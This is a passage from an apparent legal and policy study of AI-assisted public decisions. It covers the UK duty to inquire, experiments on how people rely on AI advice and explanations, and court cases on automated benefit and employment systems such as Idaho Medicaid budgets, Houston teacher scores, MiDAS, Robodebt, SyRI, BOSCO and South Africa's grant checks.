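The duty to inquire comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1977). A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. It had little time to choose the next year's intake, and teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary considered the council's plan unreasonable and ordered it to carry out its predecessors' scheme for comprehensive schools. As Huq recounts, Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary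 had addressed the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He had not informed himself adequately, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

Later cases made clear that this duty is modest. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the choice of what inquiries to make belongs mainly to the authority. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. To win, a claimant must show that the missing information was so central that the decision was irrational without it, not just that further inquiry would have been sensible.

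Suppose an official at the benefits office suspends payments because of a score of 0.65 and has never asked how often such scores are right. Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of the textbook *Administrative Law*, argues that the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He questions whether the rationality standard is enough and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq, writing in December 2026, thinks the existing standard can deal with the problem. What an authority needs to know depends on how it uses its power, so if it relies heavily on a model, the model's suitability and reliability may be central to what it needs to know.

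Under both approaches, a court would probably find against this official. The results could differ for an official who had read the supplier's claim of 90% accuracy and asked nothing more. A court applying the rationality standard might accept that as an inquiry, while a court reviewing more closely would ask whether anyone had tested the claim on the office's own cases. Craig's approach protects claimants better here, because they rarely have the test results needed to prove that relying on the claim was irrational.

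A serious inquiry into the benefits model would start with the source of its 65% estimate. The model was trained on claimants whom the office had already chosen to investigate, so the estimate may be wrong for everyone else. The office cannot check this if it keeps no record of the model's mistakes. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines how people might challenge public bodies that fail to collect such data, using the duty to inquire and the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to consider equality in their decisions.

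### What the official can truthfully write

UK benefits regulations entitle claimants to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. An official who cannot inspect how the model works can still write this explanation, as in this invented example.

> I saw the model's estimate of 65% before I decided. I do not know how the model reached it. When we tested the model on later cases, 61% of the people with estimates like yours had undeclared income, but we tested it only on people we had chosen to investigate. I used the estimate as a reason to read your bank statements. They show wages of £400 on 14 September from an employer you did not tell us about. I suspended your payments because of those wages.

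Every sentence in the letter describes something the official did, read or learned from a test, and the claimant can ask for evidence of each. The official should not write that the model "found a suspicious pattern in your behaviour", because nobody has shown that it did. The official also should not copy a feature attribution into the letter as a personal reason for the decision.

The last sentence is the hardest to verify, even for the official, because people often misjudge what influenced them. The office could make it more credible by having officials record what they found in the bank statements before they see the score. An official would then have to explain any change of mind.

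### Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

Authorities often hope that an official who sees an explanation next to a score will notice when the score is wrong. To test this, researchers need to measure separately how often people follow correct scores and how often they reject wrong ones. Overall accuracy combines the two, so it can rise just because people follow the scores more often.

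Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. None were professional car dealers or appraisers. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for 75% of them. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation. In a separate comparison, half saw only the AI's overall verdict, while the others also saw its verdict based on the photographs alone and its verdict based on the technical details alone.

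| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. The gain came from people following correct advice more often; they did not get detectably better at catching mistakes. Showing the separate verdicts made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

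When 75% of the advice was right, the separate verdicts improved decisions by about two percentage points. If only half the advice had been right and people had reacted in the same way, decisions would have got worse, because the loss of 6.1 points on wrong advice would have outweighed the gain of 4.9 points on right advice. An authority therefore cannot assume that an interface that worked well with one model will work with another.

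Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the advice. They were right between 62% and 67% of the time, depending on what they saw, because they rejected right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. If an office counts departures from the score as evidence of meaningful human involvement, it can show that officials are able to disagree with the model, but not that they disagree in the right cases.

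These results fit earlier research. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that explanations did not improve it further. Another meta-analysis, of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Professional benefits caseworkers have the same difficulty. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles on 45 difficult questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set at between 53% and 100%. With the most accurate chatbots, caseworkers got 76% right.

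On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers were right 38% of the time. Correct suggestions raised accuracy to 73%, and wrong ones lowered it by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they followed it about as often when it was poor as when it was good.

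Gosciak and colleagues' results support Craig and Huq's concern about reliability, although the study did not vary explanations and its caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide claims. If experienced people cannot judge a system's accuracy by using it, an authority has to measure the accuracy and tell its officials the result.

### Explanations that point to evidence

Officials may do better if the explanation points to evidence they can check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool that gives such explanations on debt cases from the Los Angeles Superior Court. When a debtor does not respond to the lawsuit, a company that has bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check whether its documents meet the legal requirements. The tool recommends an answer on each requirement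 and quotes the passages it relies on. It discards any quotation it cannot find in the original documents.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the tool. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time on each requirement. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on whether the company had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. The students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

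This experiment compared using the AI with using no AI, so it cannot show how much the quotations contributed. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys spend about four, and a hurried official might read only the recommendation.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of evidence. It compared how accurately people checked factual claims with different kinds of AI assistance, on claims about which the AI was not very confident. Showing people the evidence the AI had gathered, but not its verdict, was the only form of assistance tested that raised their accuracy on claims the AI had judged correctly (from 71.3% to 79.3%) without lowering it on claims the AI had got wrong.

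*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested a related approach, "evaluative" AI, which helps a person weigh possible answers instead of defending one recommendation. Participants had to choose the legal provision under which to report illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people using the evaluative version chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than people given conventional explanations.

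Officials are also unlikely to treat a poor explanation as a warning. According to research summarised in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI's decision is correct but its explanation is flawed, most people try to reconcile the two before they doubt the decision. They are more likely to question the decision if its visual and written explanations conflict.

These findings support showing benefits officials the bank statements and the dates before any score. Evidence helps only if officials can check it. They can look up whether wages arrived in September, but nothing in the file can confirm that a late report combined with a recent move means a 65% chance of undeclared income. An explanation of the score therefore gives them little to check except the dates of the report and the move.

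### Advice that fits an existing belief

A person over-relies on advice when they accept wrong advice they would have rejected if they had been more careful. They rely on it selectively when they accept it more readily if it fits what they already believe. An official who always follows the model treats all claimants alike in that respect, but one who follows it mainly when it recommends suspending foreign claimants makes the outcomes less fair than the model's own recommendations.

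Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both tendencies in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants decided on teachers' contracts using a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the prediction if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert.

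The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' apparent ethnic background. Participants followed the prediction more often when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which was run with 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, in which case the result may not last. These experiments did not test explanations, and finding no extra trust in algorithms does not show that officials trust them to the right degree.

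Prior beliefs can also make people reject good advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering questions about long texts appeared to override accurate AI suggestions because they had already formed a strong opinion from their first reading. Having officials record their own view before they see the score protects them from wrong advice but may also make them defend a mistaken first impression.

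Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried warning people about bias as they made decisions. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to defendants whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers paired each criminal history with Black and white men and women, so differences in the records could not explain differences in treatment. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

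Participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone. Most of this improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced between groups, because adding the charts made only a marginal difference. The charts also did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a recommendation because a machine made it. The researchers produced the charts with a random number generator, so the charts did not describe any real model. Any benefit from the charts must therefore have come from prompting people to think about bias, which an authority could do without an explanation method.

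An office can check its own records for selective reliance by comparing how often officials accept recommendations to suspend claimants from different groups when the evidence on file is similar. If officials accept 90% of these recommendations for one group and 70% for another, their beliefs about the groups may be affecting their decisions.

### Whether affected people understand explanations

Explanations designed for officials or engineers may leave out what affected people want to know. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that people deciding whether to contest a decision need to know what the system is for and how the authority uses it, as well as how the system weighs features.

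Researchers often test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict what it will do. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five explanation methods this way, including LIME and anchors, on text and tables of data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the model's output from tables, and a method based on typical examples helped them predict how the output would change if the input changed. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped.

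People have also preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones without understanding decisions any better. Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne reported in 2022 on an experiment in which 127 people learned to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Counterfactual explanations made their predictions more accurate than descriptions that explained nothing, but no more accurate than statements of what had caused each decision. Participants still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying than the causal ones and trusted them more. They also understood explanations about categories more easily than ones about quantities, which suggests that claimants may find a statement about a late report easier to use than one about a debt ratio.

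People who can predict what a model will do may still miss its errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed this in 2021 in experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw a formula with few features, which made the model easier to predict. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

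Unlike these participants, who knew only what they saw about the apartments, a claimant knows when they sent the report and where the £400 came from. The best test of a decision letter would therefore measure whether people notice that a fact about themselves is wrong. Experiments that ask people to predict a model's output cannot show this.

### Trust and the intention to appeal

Explanations affect how people feel about a decision. A November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which AI had assisted with the decision. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

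| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked); 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

In the study, explanations built trust mainly by making people feel that the process was fair. Feeling respected mattered most, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

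The three groups received different explanations, but the announcement describes no comparison between correct and incorrect rulings, so it is unclear why the intention to appeal fell. People with a weak case may have understood that they would lose again, which would save them time and money. Or people may have become less willing to challenge any ruling, including a wrong one, which is the danger Wasserman Rozen and colleagues warned of.

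A 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues gives some support to that warning. Its 30 participants used a program that recommended meals. Some saw real explanations, and others saw sentences that had the form of an explanation but contained no information. Both seemed to produce similar levels of trust. The experiment was small and the stakes were low, but it shows why trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality.

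More trust also does not always lead to better judgements. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people used a chatbot to look for information. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answers were right and worse when they were wrong.

Feeling respected may have value even if it does not help anyone find errors. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine explanations of AI in courts under several theories of procedural justice. In some of these theories, the chance to contest a decision matters because it lets people correct errors, and in others because it respects their dignity. An explanation that is merely plausible is hard to defend on either view, because it hides errors and is used to reassure people who are entitled to the truth.

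### Telling information from persuasion

An experiment can separate the two effects if some decisions are wrong and participants have enough evidence to tell which ones. The next table shows a hypothetical group of 100 claimants whose payments the benefits office has suspended. Of these, 65 have undeclared income and 35 declared all their income.

| Letter | Appeals by the 65 with undeclared income | Appeals by the 35 who declared everything | All appeals |
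|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 39 (60%) | 21 (60%) | 60 |
| Informative explanation | 26 (40%) | 28 (80%) | 54 |
| Persuasive explanation | 26 (40%) | 14 (40%) | 40 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals. An office that looked only at the total would choose the persuasive letter, even though 7 fewer honest claimants appeal with it than with no explanation. The useful measure is the gap between the two appeal rates, which is 40 percentage points for the informative letter and zero for the persuasive one.

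Researchers could randomly assign participants to a right or a wrong decision, and to a faithful explanation, no explanation, or an equally long and polite text that gives no reasons. If the text without reasons reduced appeals as much as the faithful explanation, the tone would probably explain the reduction. They should also include different kinds of error, because a letter that reveals a wrong date may not reveal that the office misread its legal powers. Asking participants why they would appeal would show whether they had found the actual error.

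Even in a well-designed online experiment, participants imagine losing money they never had, and do not know the facts of the case as they would know their own. They do not have to meet a deadline, find an adviser or worry about annoying the office that pays their rent. People who say they would appeal also might not do so. In the Dublin study, people without an explanation rated their intention to appeal at 5.26 out of 7 on average, but Worledge and colleagues report that defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases in the Los Angeles Superior Court. Those are lawsuits, not benefit decisions, but they show how often people do nothing when a court may order them to pay.

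Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases went through it.

A benefits office could help fill this gap by randomly sending claimants one of two letters, each giving all the reasons the law requires. Independent reviewers would then need to check a random sample of the suspensions, including those nobody had appealed. Otherwise, the office could not tell whether claimants who stayed silent had accepted a correct decision or a wrong one. If the reviewers found that a suspension was wrong, the office would have to restore the payments even if the claimant had not asked.

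## Court cases on benefits and public employment

In the best-known court cases about automated decisions on benefits and public employment, people received a smaller budget, a poor score, a debt or a refusal. They sued because they could not find out why, or could not get a mistake corrected. No authority had sent them a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation.

### Idaho budgets that fell without a reason

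Idaho's Medicaid programme, which funds health care and support, sets an annual budget for each adult with developmental disabilities living outside an institution. An assessor records the person's needs on a form, and software calculates the budget from the answers. Judge Lynn Winmill explained in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) that the software ran a spreadsheet that started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One claimant's budget started at $24,476.75, fell by $3,190.68 because of her age and rose by $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before further adjustments.

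Idaho's health department cut people's budgets in 2011 and called the reasons trade secrets, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a summary by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the claimants. The notices included a copy of the assessor's entries but did not explain why the budget was lower than the year before. In a 2014 ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), Judge Winmill found that the notices listed factors that might have affected a budget without identifying which ones had affected that person's. A federal appeals court agreed in 2015, holding that the state had to give people enough detail to prepare a response.

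The department could easily have done this by comparing the two years line by line, because each answer in the spreadsheet adds or subtracts its own sum regardless of the other answers. Suppose an assessor recorded that a person needed "total support" with using the toilet one year, worth $6,000, and only "assistance" the next, worth $4,000. The department could state in the notice that this change cut the budget by $2,000, and a carer could testify that the person's needs had not changed. If the department had instead changed the sums in the spreadsheet, it would have to say so in the notice, because evidence about the person's needs would not help to challenge that change.

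By 2016 the claimants' lawyers had examined the tool. The department had started with 3,512 past records, discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong and used only 733. One unusable record gave a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool would give between 10% and 15% of participants too little, but they had never checked the actual number. Staff had reconsidered budgets on request, and raised 62% of those they reconsidered, until the state abolished this step. The figure shows how much staff had been correcting, but it is not the tool's overall error rate, since people with poor budgets were presumably more likely to ask. Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, in breach of due process.

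Winmill also ruled on the secrecy of a paper scoring booklet. Assessors scored each person in the booklet, which was about 20 pages long, and copied the points onto worksheets by hand. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Claimants could look at parts of the booklet but could not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing, because a publisher owned the copyright. Winmill applied the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* and decided that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed the harm to the publisher. The department could protect the publisher by disclosing only the relevant pages, under a court order limiting their use.

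The ruling also addressed participants' need for help, which a better notice could not meet. One service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and that none could prepare an appeal without a lot of help. Winmill held that, before confirming a cut, the department had to obtain a commitment from a competent person to help each participant and could not assume that somebody would volunteer.

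The parties settled later that year, and the department agreed to build a new tool, but ten years later it still has not done so. It chose an assessment called the SIS-A, whose publisher refused to let claimants see the user's manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho. The publisher then stopped working with the state. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt for missing a 2022 deadline, but ordered it only to pay the claimants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He did not blame it for choosing the SIS-A, because nobody seemed to have foreseen the problem with the manual. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), a budget paper from January,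 describes the department as "back to square one".

The claimants have still gained a good deal. The state had to publish its formulas, and people can now request their full assessment. Until a new system is ready, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. That protection probably helps most of them more than an explanation of the cut would.

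### Houston scores that nobody could check

Houston's school district evaluated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the company SAS. It estimates how much a teacher's pupils improved in tests compared with the improvement predicted from their earlier results. The district announced a goal of dismissing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. Teachers learned their scores, but SAS treated the algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district.

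Seven Houston teachers and their union sued the school district. Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on the case in his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). Earlier decisions of the regional appeals court require a district to tell a teacher facing dismissal the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. The Houston teachers could not do this, because neither they nor the district could recalculate a score to check for data-entry mistakes or faulty code. The district had also told teachers that it would not correct an individual teacher's score, because that meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district and might change everyone else's results.

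Smith therefore refused to dismiss the claim that the district had denied the teachers fair procedure. He rejected their separate argument that the scores were too irrational to use, because a crude measure can still be rational. He also declined to make SAS reveal its algorithms, reasoning that if a public body cannot make fair decisions with a secret algorithm, the remedy is to stop it from using the algorithm for those decisions.

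The case never went to trial. In October 2017, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The union's announcement, reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), called this a huge victory. The agreement protected jobs, but no teacher received an explanation of a score. The opinion is weaker as a precedent than its fame suggests, because Smith decided only that the claim could proceed.

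### Averages treated as evidence of fraud or debt

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. The system compared claimants' records with employers' reports and flagged discrepancies. One of its methods spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly across its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of the quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when they truthfully reported no income.

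MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, or MiDAS treated the answer as unsatisfactory, it could find the person guilty of fraud without any official reviewing the case. The notice said in general terms that the person had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information, without identifying the false statement. The agency demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the sum, and collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds.

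The 93% error rate often reported for MiDAS comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 fraud findings made entirely by computer. A fuller review in 2017 covered findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings (roughly 70%) were wrong. The authority wrongly accused thousands of people even in cases that its staff handled. The error rate in those cases was about half that of the others, but the cases may have differed in other ways, so the table does not prove that staff involvement reduced errors.

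The agency paid back about $21 million, but the people it had accused also wanted compensation for the harm the accusations had done. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), three of them argued that the agency had taken their property without due process. The court held by four votes to three that people could claim money from the state for breaching the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution left enforcement to another branch of government or another branch had provided an adequate remedy. About 40,000 workers could then sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state agreed to settle for $20 million a few months later, so no court ruled after a trial on what a proper notice should have contained.

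Australia made a similar mistake with a whole year's income. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, its welfare agency compared the fortnightly income that benefit claimants had reported with the annual earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures did not match and the person did not resolve the difference, the agency divided the annual figure by 26. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging made it appear that they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and so owed money for benefits they were fully entitled to. In early letters, the agency asked people to check their annual income online but did not make clear that it would average that income if they did not reply. Many people had to find payslips from years before to disprove the result.

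The legal problem was that benefit law measured entitlement by what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. In *Amato v Commonwealth* in November 2019, the government conceded that it had no material capable of showing that Deanna Amato owed the debt it had claimed from her, and the Federal Court made the orders by consent. In 2021 the same court approved a A$112 million class settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. Justice Bernard Murphy recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it, which it was to refund. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against the scheme before it began. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

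Better Robodebt letters would have helped some people object sooner, but the debts would still have been unlawful. Any welfare lawyer would have seen what was wrong if the agency had explained that it divided the year's income by 26.

### Secret screening in the Netherlands

People can also object to a system before it has produced any decision about them. SyRI (System Risk Indication) allowed Dutch authorities to combine up to 17 categories of government data, including work, tax, housing, debt and benefit records. A risk model then picked out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, for possible investigation. The state used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. It did not tell residents when it processed their data or stored a risk report about them, although they could ask to see the register.

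Civil society groups and a trade union challenged the SyRI legislation, and the District Court of The Hague gave its ruling on 5 February 2020. The government said that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but it would not disclose the risk model or its indicators because people might adapt their behaviour. The court could not check the government's description, and noted that the law would also have allowed more complex methods, including self-learning ones. It also could not tell whether the model discriminated against people with low incomes or a migrant background.

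The court based its ruling on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on private life, because SyRI was not transparent and verifiable enough. It declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

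The judgment ended SyRI, but nobody learned why the model had selected them. The court demanded a lot of a system that only selected people for investigation, where an authority has its best argument for secrecy. Still, it did not require the state to publish every indicator, and a similar scheme might survive if the model were independently checked and the people it reported were notified.

### Access to code in Spain

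Spain's Supreme Court also addressed secrecy in September 2025, in a case about access to source code (judgment 1119/2025). A government program called BOSCO checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was rejecting some people who met the conditions, and asked for its source code. Lower courts denied the request, citing intellectual property and the security of government systems.

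The Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. It relied on the right of access to public information, and held that authorities that use programs to decide on social rights must let people see how those programs work. Intellectual property did not outweigh the right of access for a program that the state itself used to apply public rules. The ruling goes further than Smith's in Houston, which let a private company keep its trade secret.

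BOSCO's source code is of little direct use to a family that has lost its discount, but a programmer and a lawyer can compare it with the conditions in the legislation it is supposed to apply and find a mistake that affects thousands of households. A family's own refusal letter or appeal is unlikely to reveal such a mistake. The code of a machine-learning model would reveal much less without the model's learned parameters.

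### Automatic refusals in South Africa

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without enough to live on. It is now worth R370 a month. Since 2022 people have had to apply online, and computers check each applicant against government databases and bank records. The bank check adds up the month's deposits and disqualifies anyone who received more than R624. Refused applicants typically learned only that the agency had identified another source of income.

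In the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala found that this "fully automated" check was unfair and unreasonable because it treated every deposit as income. An applicant could lose the grant because a relative repaid a loan or sent money meant for someone else in the household. The databases were also out of date, listing people as employed or studying when they no longer were. The government argued that applicants should keep its databases up to date, which Twala called absurd.

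Applicants could appeal, but the regulations barred them from submitting new evidence. Someone with proof that a deposit was a loan could not submit it, and the appeal repeated the checks that had produced the refusal. The government conceded in court that this procedure was too narrow.

Twala based the ruling on the constitutional rights to social assistance and equality, not on a duty to give reasons. He found that the government had used the checks to limit the number of recipients and the cost. He defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments. He also struck down both automated checks and the ban on new evidence, and ordered the government to accept applications in person.

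In *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley blames the online process for a steep fall in the number of recipients. The judgment records that approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. But the government lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 at about the same time, so automation cannot explain the whole fall.

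The order has not taken effect because the government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The claimants told the court that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals failed, according to allAfrica (2026). The 99% figure is weak evidence of how many refusals were correct, since an appeal that repeats the same check without new evidence will nearly always give the same answer. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the government's warning that complying with the order could cost up to R139 billion a year. The court had not given judgment as of 25 November, according to Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). About 8 million people receive the grant, and the existing eligibility regulations remain in force for now.

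### What each legal ground can achieve

| Case | What the system did | Main legal ground | What claimants obtained | Did an explanation come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Added and subtracted fixed sums | Inadequate notice; unreliable tool | Restored budgets; a new tool still to come | Partly, through published formulas and assessment papers |
| Houston | Estimated teachers' effect on test results | No means of checking accuracy | No dismissals on scores that teachers cannot check | No |
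| Michigan | Matched records and averaged earnings | Loss of property without due process | Refunds and a $20 million settlement | No individual explanation from the litigation |
| Australia | Averaged annual income | No legal basis for the debts | Refunds and compensation | The method became public, largely through lawsuits and inquiries |
| Netherlands | Compared linked data with a secret risk model | Disproportionate interference with private life | End of the scheme | No |
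| Spain | Applied eligibility rules | Access to public information | An order to disclose the source code | For experts, not for each household |
| South Africa | Compared bank deposits with a limit and searched databases | Rights to social assistance and equality | An order on hold during the appeal | No |

A claimant who wins because a notice was inadequate may gain only a better notice. The authority can then make the same benefit cut, unless writing the new notice reveals that the cut had no good basis. In Idaho, the claimants first won on notice and then challenged the tool. By March 2016 the case had lasted more than four years, and Judge Winmill ordered the department to pay $400,234 towards the claimants' lawyers' fees.

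People who suspect a mistake in their score but cannot find it can argue that nobody can check the score. The Houston teachers did not have to prove that any score was wrong, which they lacked the information to do. Anyone making this argument must also show that the Constitution protects what they stand to lose, which is difficult, and much more so for first-time applicants.

Claims about private life do not require a lost benefit or a wrong result, so organisations could challenge SyRI on behalf of everyone whose data it might use. This ground can end a whole scheme, but a court that relies on it need not decide whether the scheme was right about any particular person. An agency could also answer such a claim by improving its safeguards, but that would not have made Robodebt lawful, because the scheme lacked legal authority. Lack of legal authority is the strongest ground for people who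 want their money back, because the agency loses however accurate or well explained its calculation is. The invented benefits office would be most vulnerable on this ground.

### Simple systems and untested models

Most of these authorities could have explained their decisions without a post-hoc method. Idaho could have explained its budgets with subtraction, and Australia could have explained its debts with division. South Africa's agency could have told each applicant which deposits it had counted, and Michigan's could have named the weeks in which it thought a claimant had lied. Italy's teacher-placement rulings, described earlier, also concerned rules that people had written. The problems were secrecy, bad data, an unlawful policy or the lack of anyone with the power to correct mistakes, and explanation software would not have fixed them.

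Houston is the main exception, because EVAAS is a statistical model in which one teacher's score depends on the results of many others. The Dutch government never showed what kind of model SyRI used. Few courts have ruled on a complex learned model that an authority had explained with a method such as SHAP or LIME. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice set a standard for explaining automated profiling without examining any such method, and the American *Loomis* case concerned a proprietary risk score whose workings the court never saw.

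The existing rulings suggest how a court might approach a learned model. Idaho had to tell people why their budget had fallen since the previous year. If a learned model set the budgets, the department could use SHAP with the person's own file from the previous year as the reference group. The shares assigned to each fact would then add up to the change in the budget, provided that the department had not also changed the model. This would address why the budget fell, but the shares would not show when two facts count for more together than separately, as in the benefits example.

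The same method would not have satisfied Smith. A Houston teacher who learned that one class had lowered her score by two points still could not have checked whether SAS had the right pupils and test results, or whether its code worked. To let teachers challenge their scores, the district would have needed the underlying data, a way for an independent expert to rerun the calculation, and a willingness to correct the result.

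Cases about simple systems are more likely to reach a court than cases about learned models, so the shortage of rulings on learned models does not show that they cause fewer problems. Averaging and faulty bank checks produce mistakes that a claimant can recognise from payslips or a bank statement, and lawyers can then find thousands of others with the same complaint. Someone misjudged by a learned model may see nothing obviously wrong, and the next person may have been misjudged for a different reason. When a case about a learned model does reach a court, the authority and the claimant's expert may produce different sets of shares, both correctly calculated, and the judges will have no precedent for choosing between them.

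## Risk scores and algorithmic evidence in criminal justice

Criminal courts used statistical scores long before they were called AI. Many of these scores estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again, and judges, prison staff and parole boards see them before making decisions about that person. Police and prosecutors also use software to produce evidence, for example by comparing a suspect's face or DNA with an image or sample from a crime. In both cases the person may lose their liberty, and the supplier often refuses to say how the software works.

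### How a reoffending score is built

Developers build a risk score from records of people whom courts or prisons have released. They look at who was arrested again within a fixed period (often two years), then give facts such as age and previous convictions weights that help to separate people who were rearrested from those who were not. The score therefore predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do.

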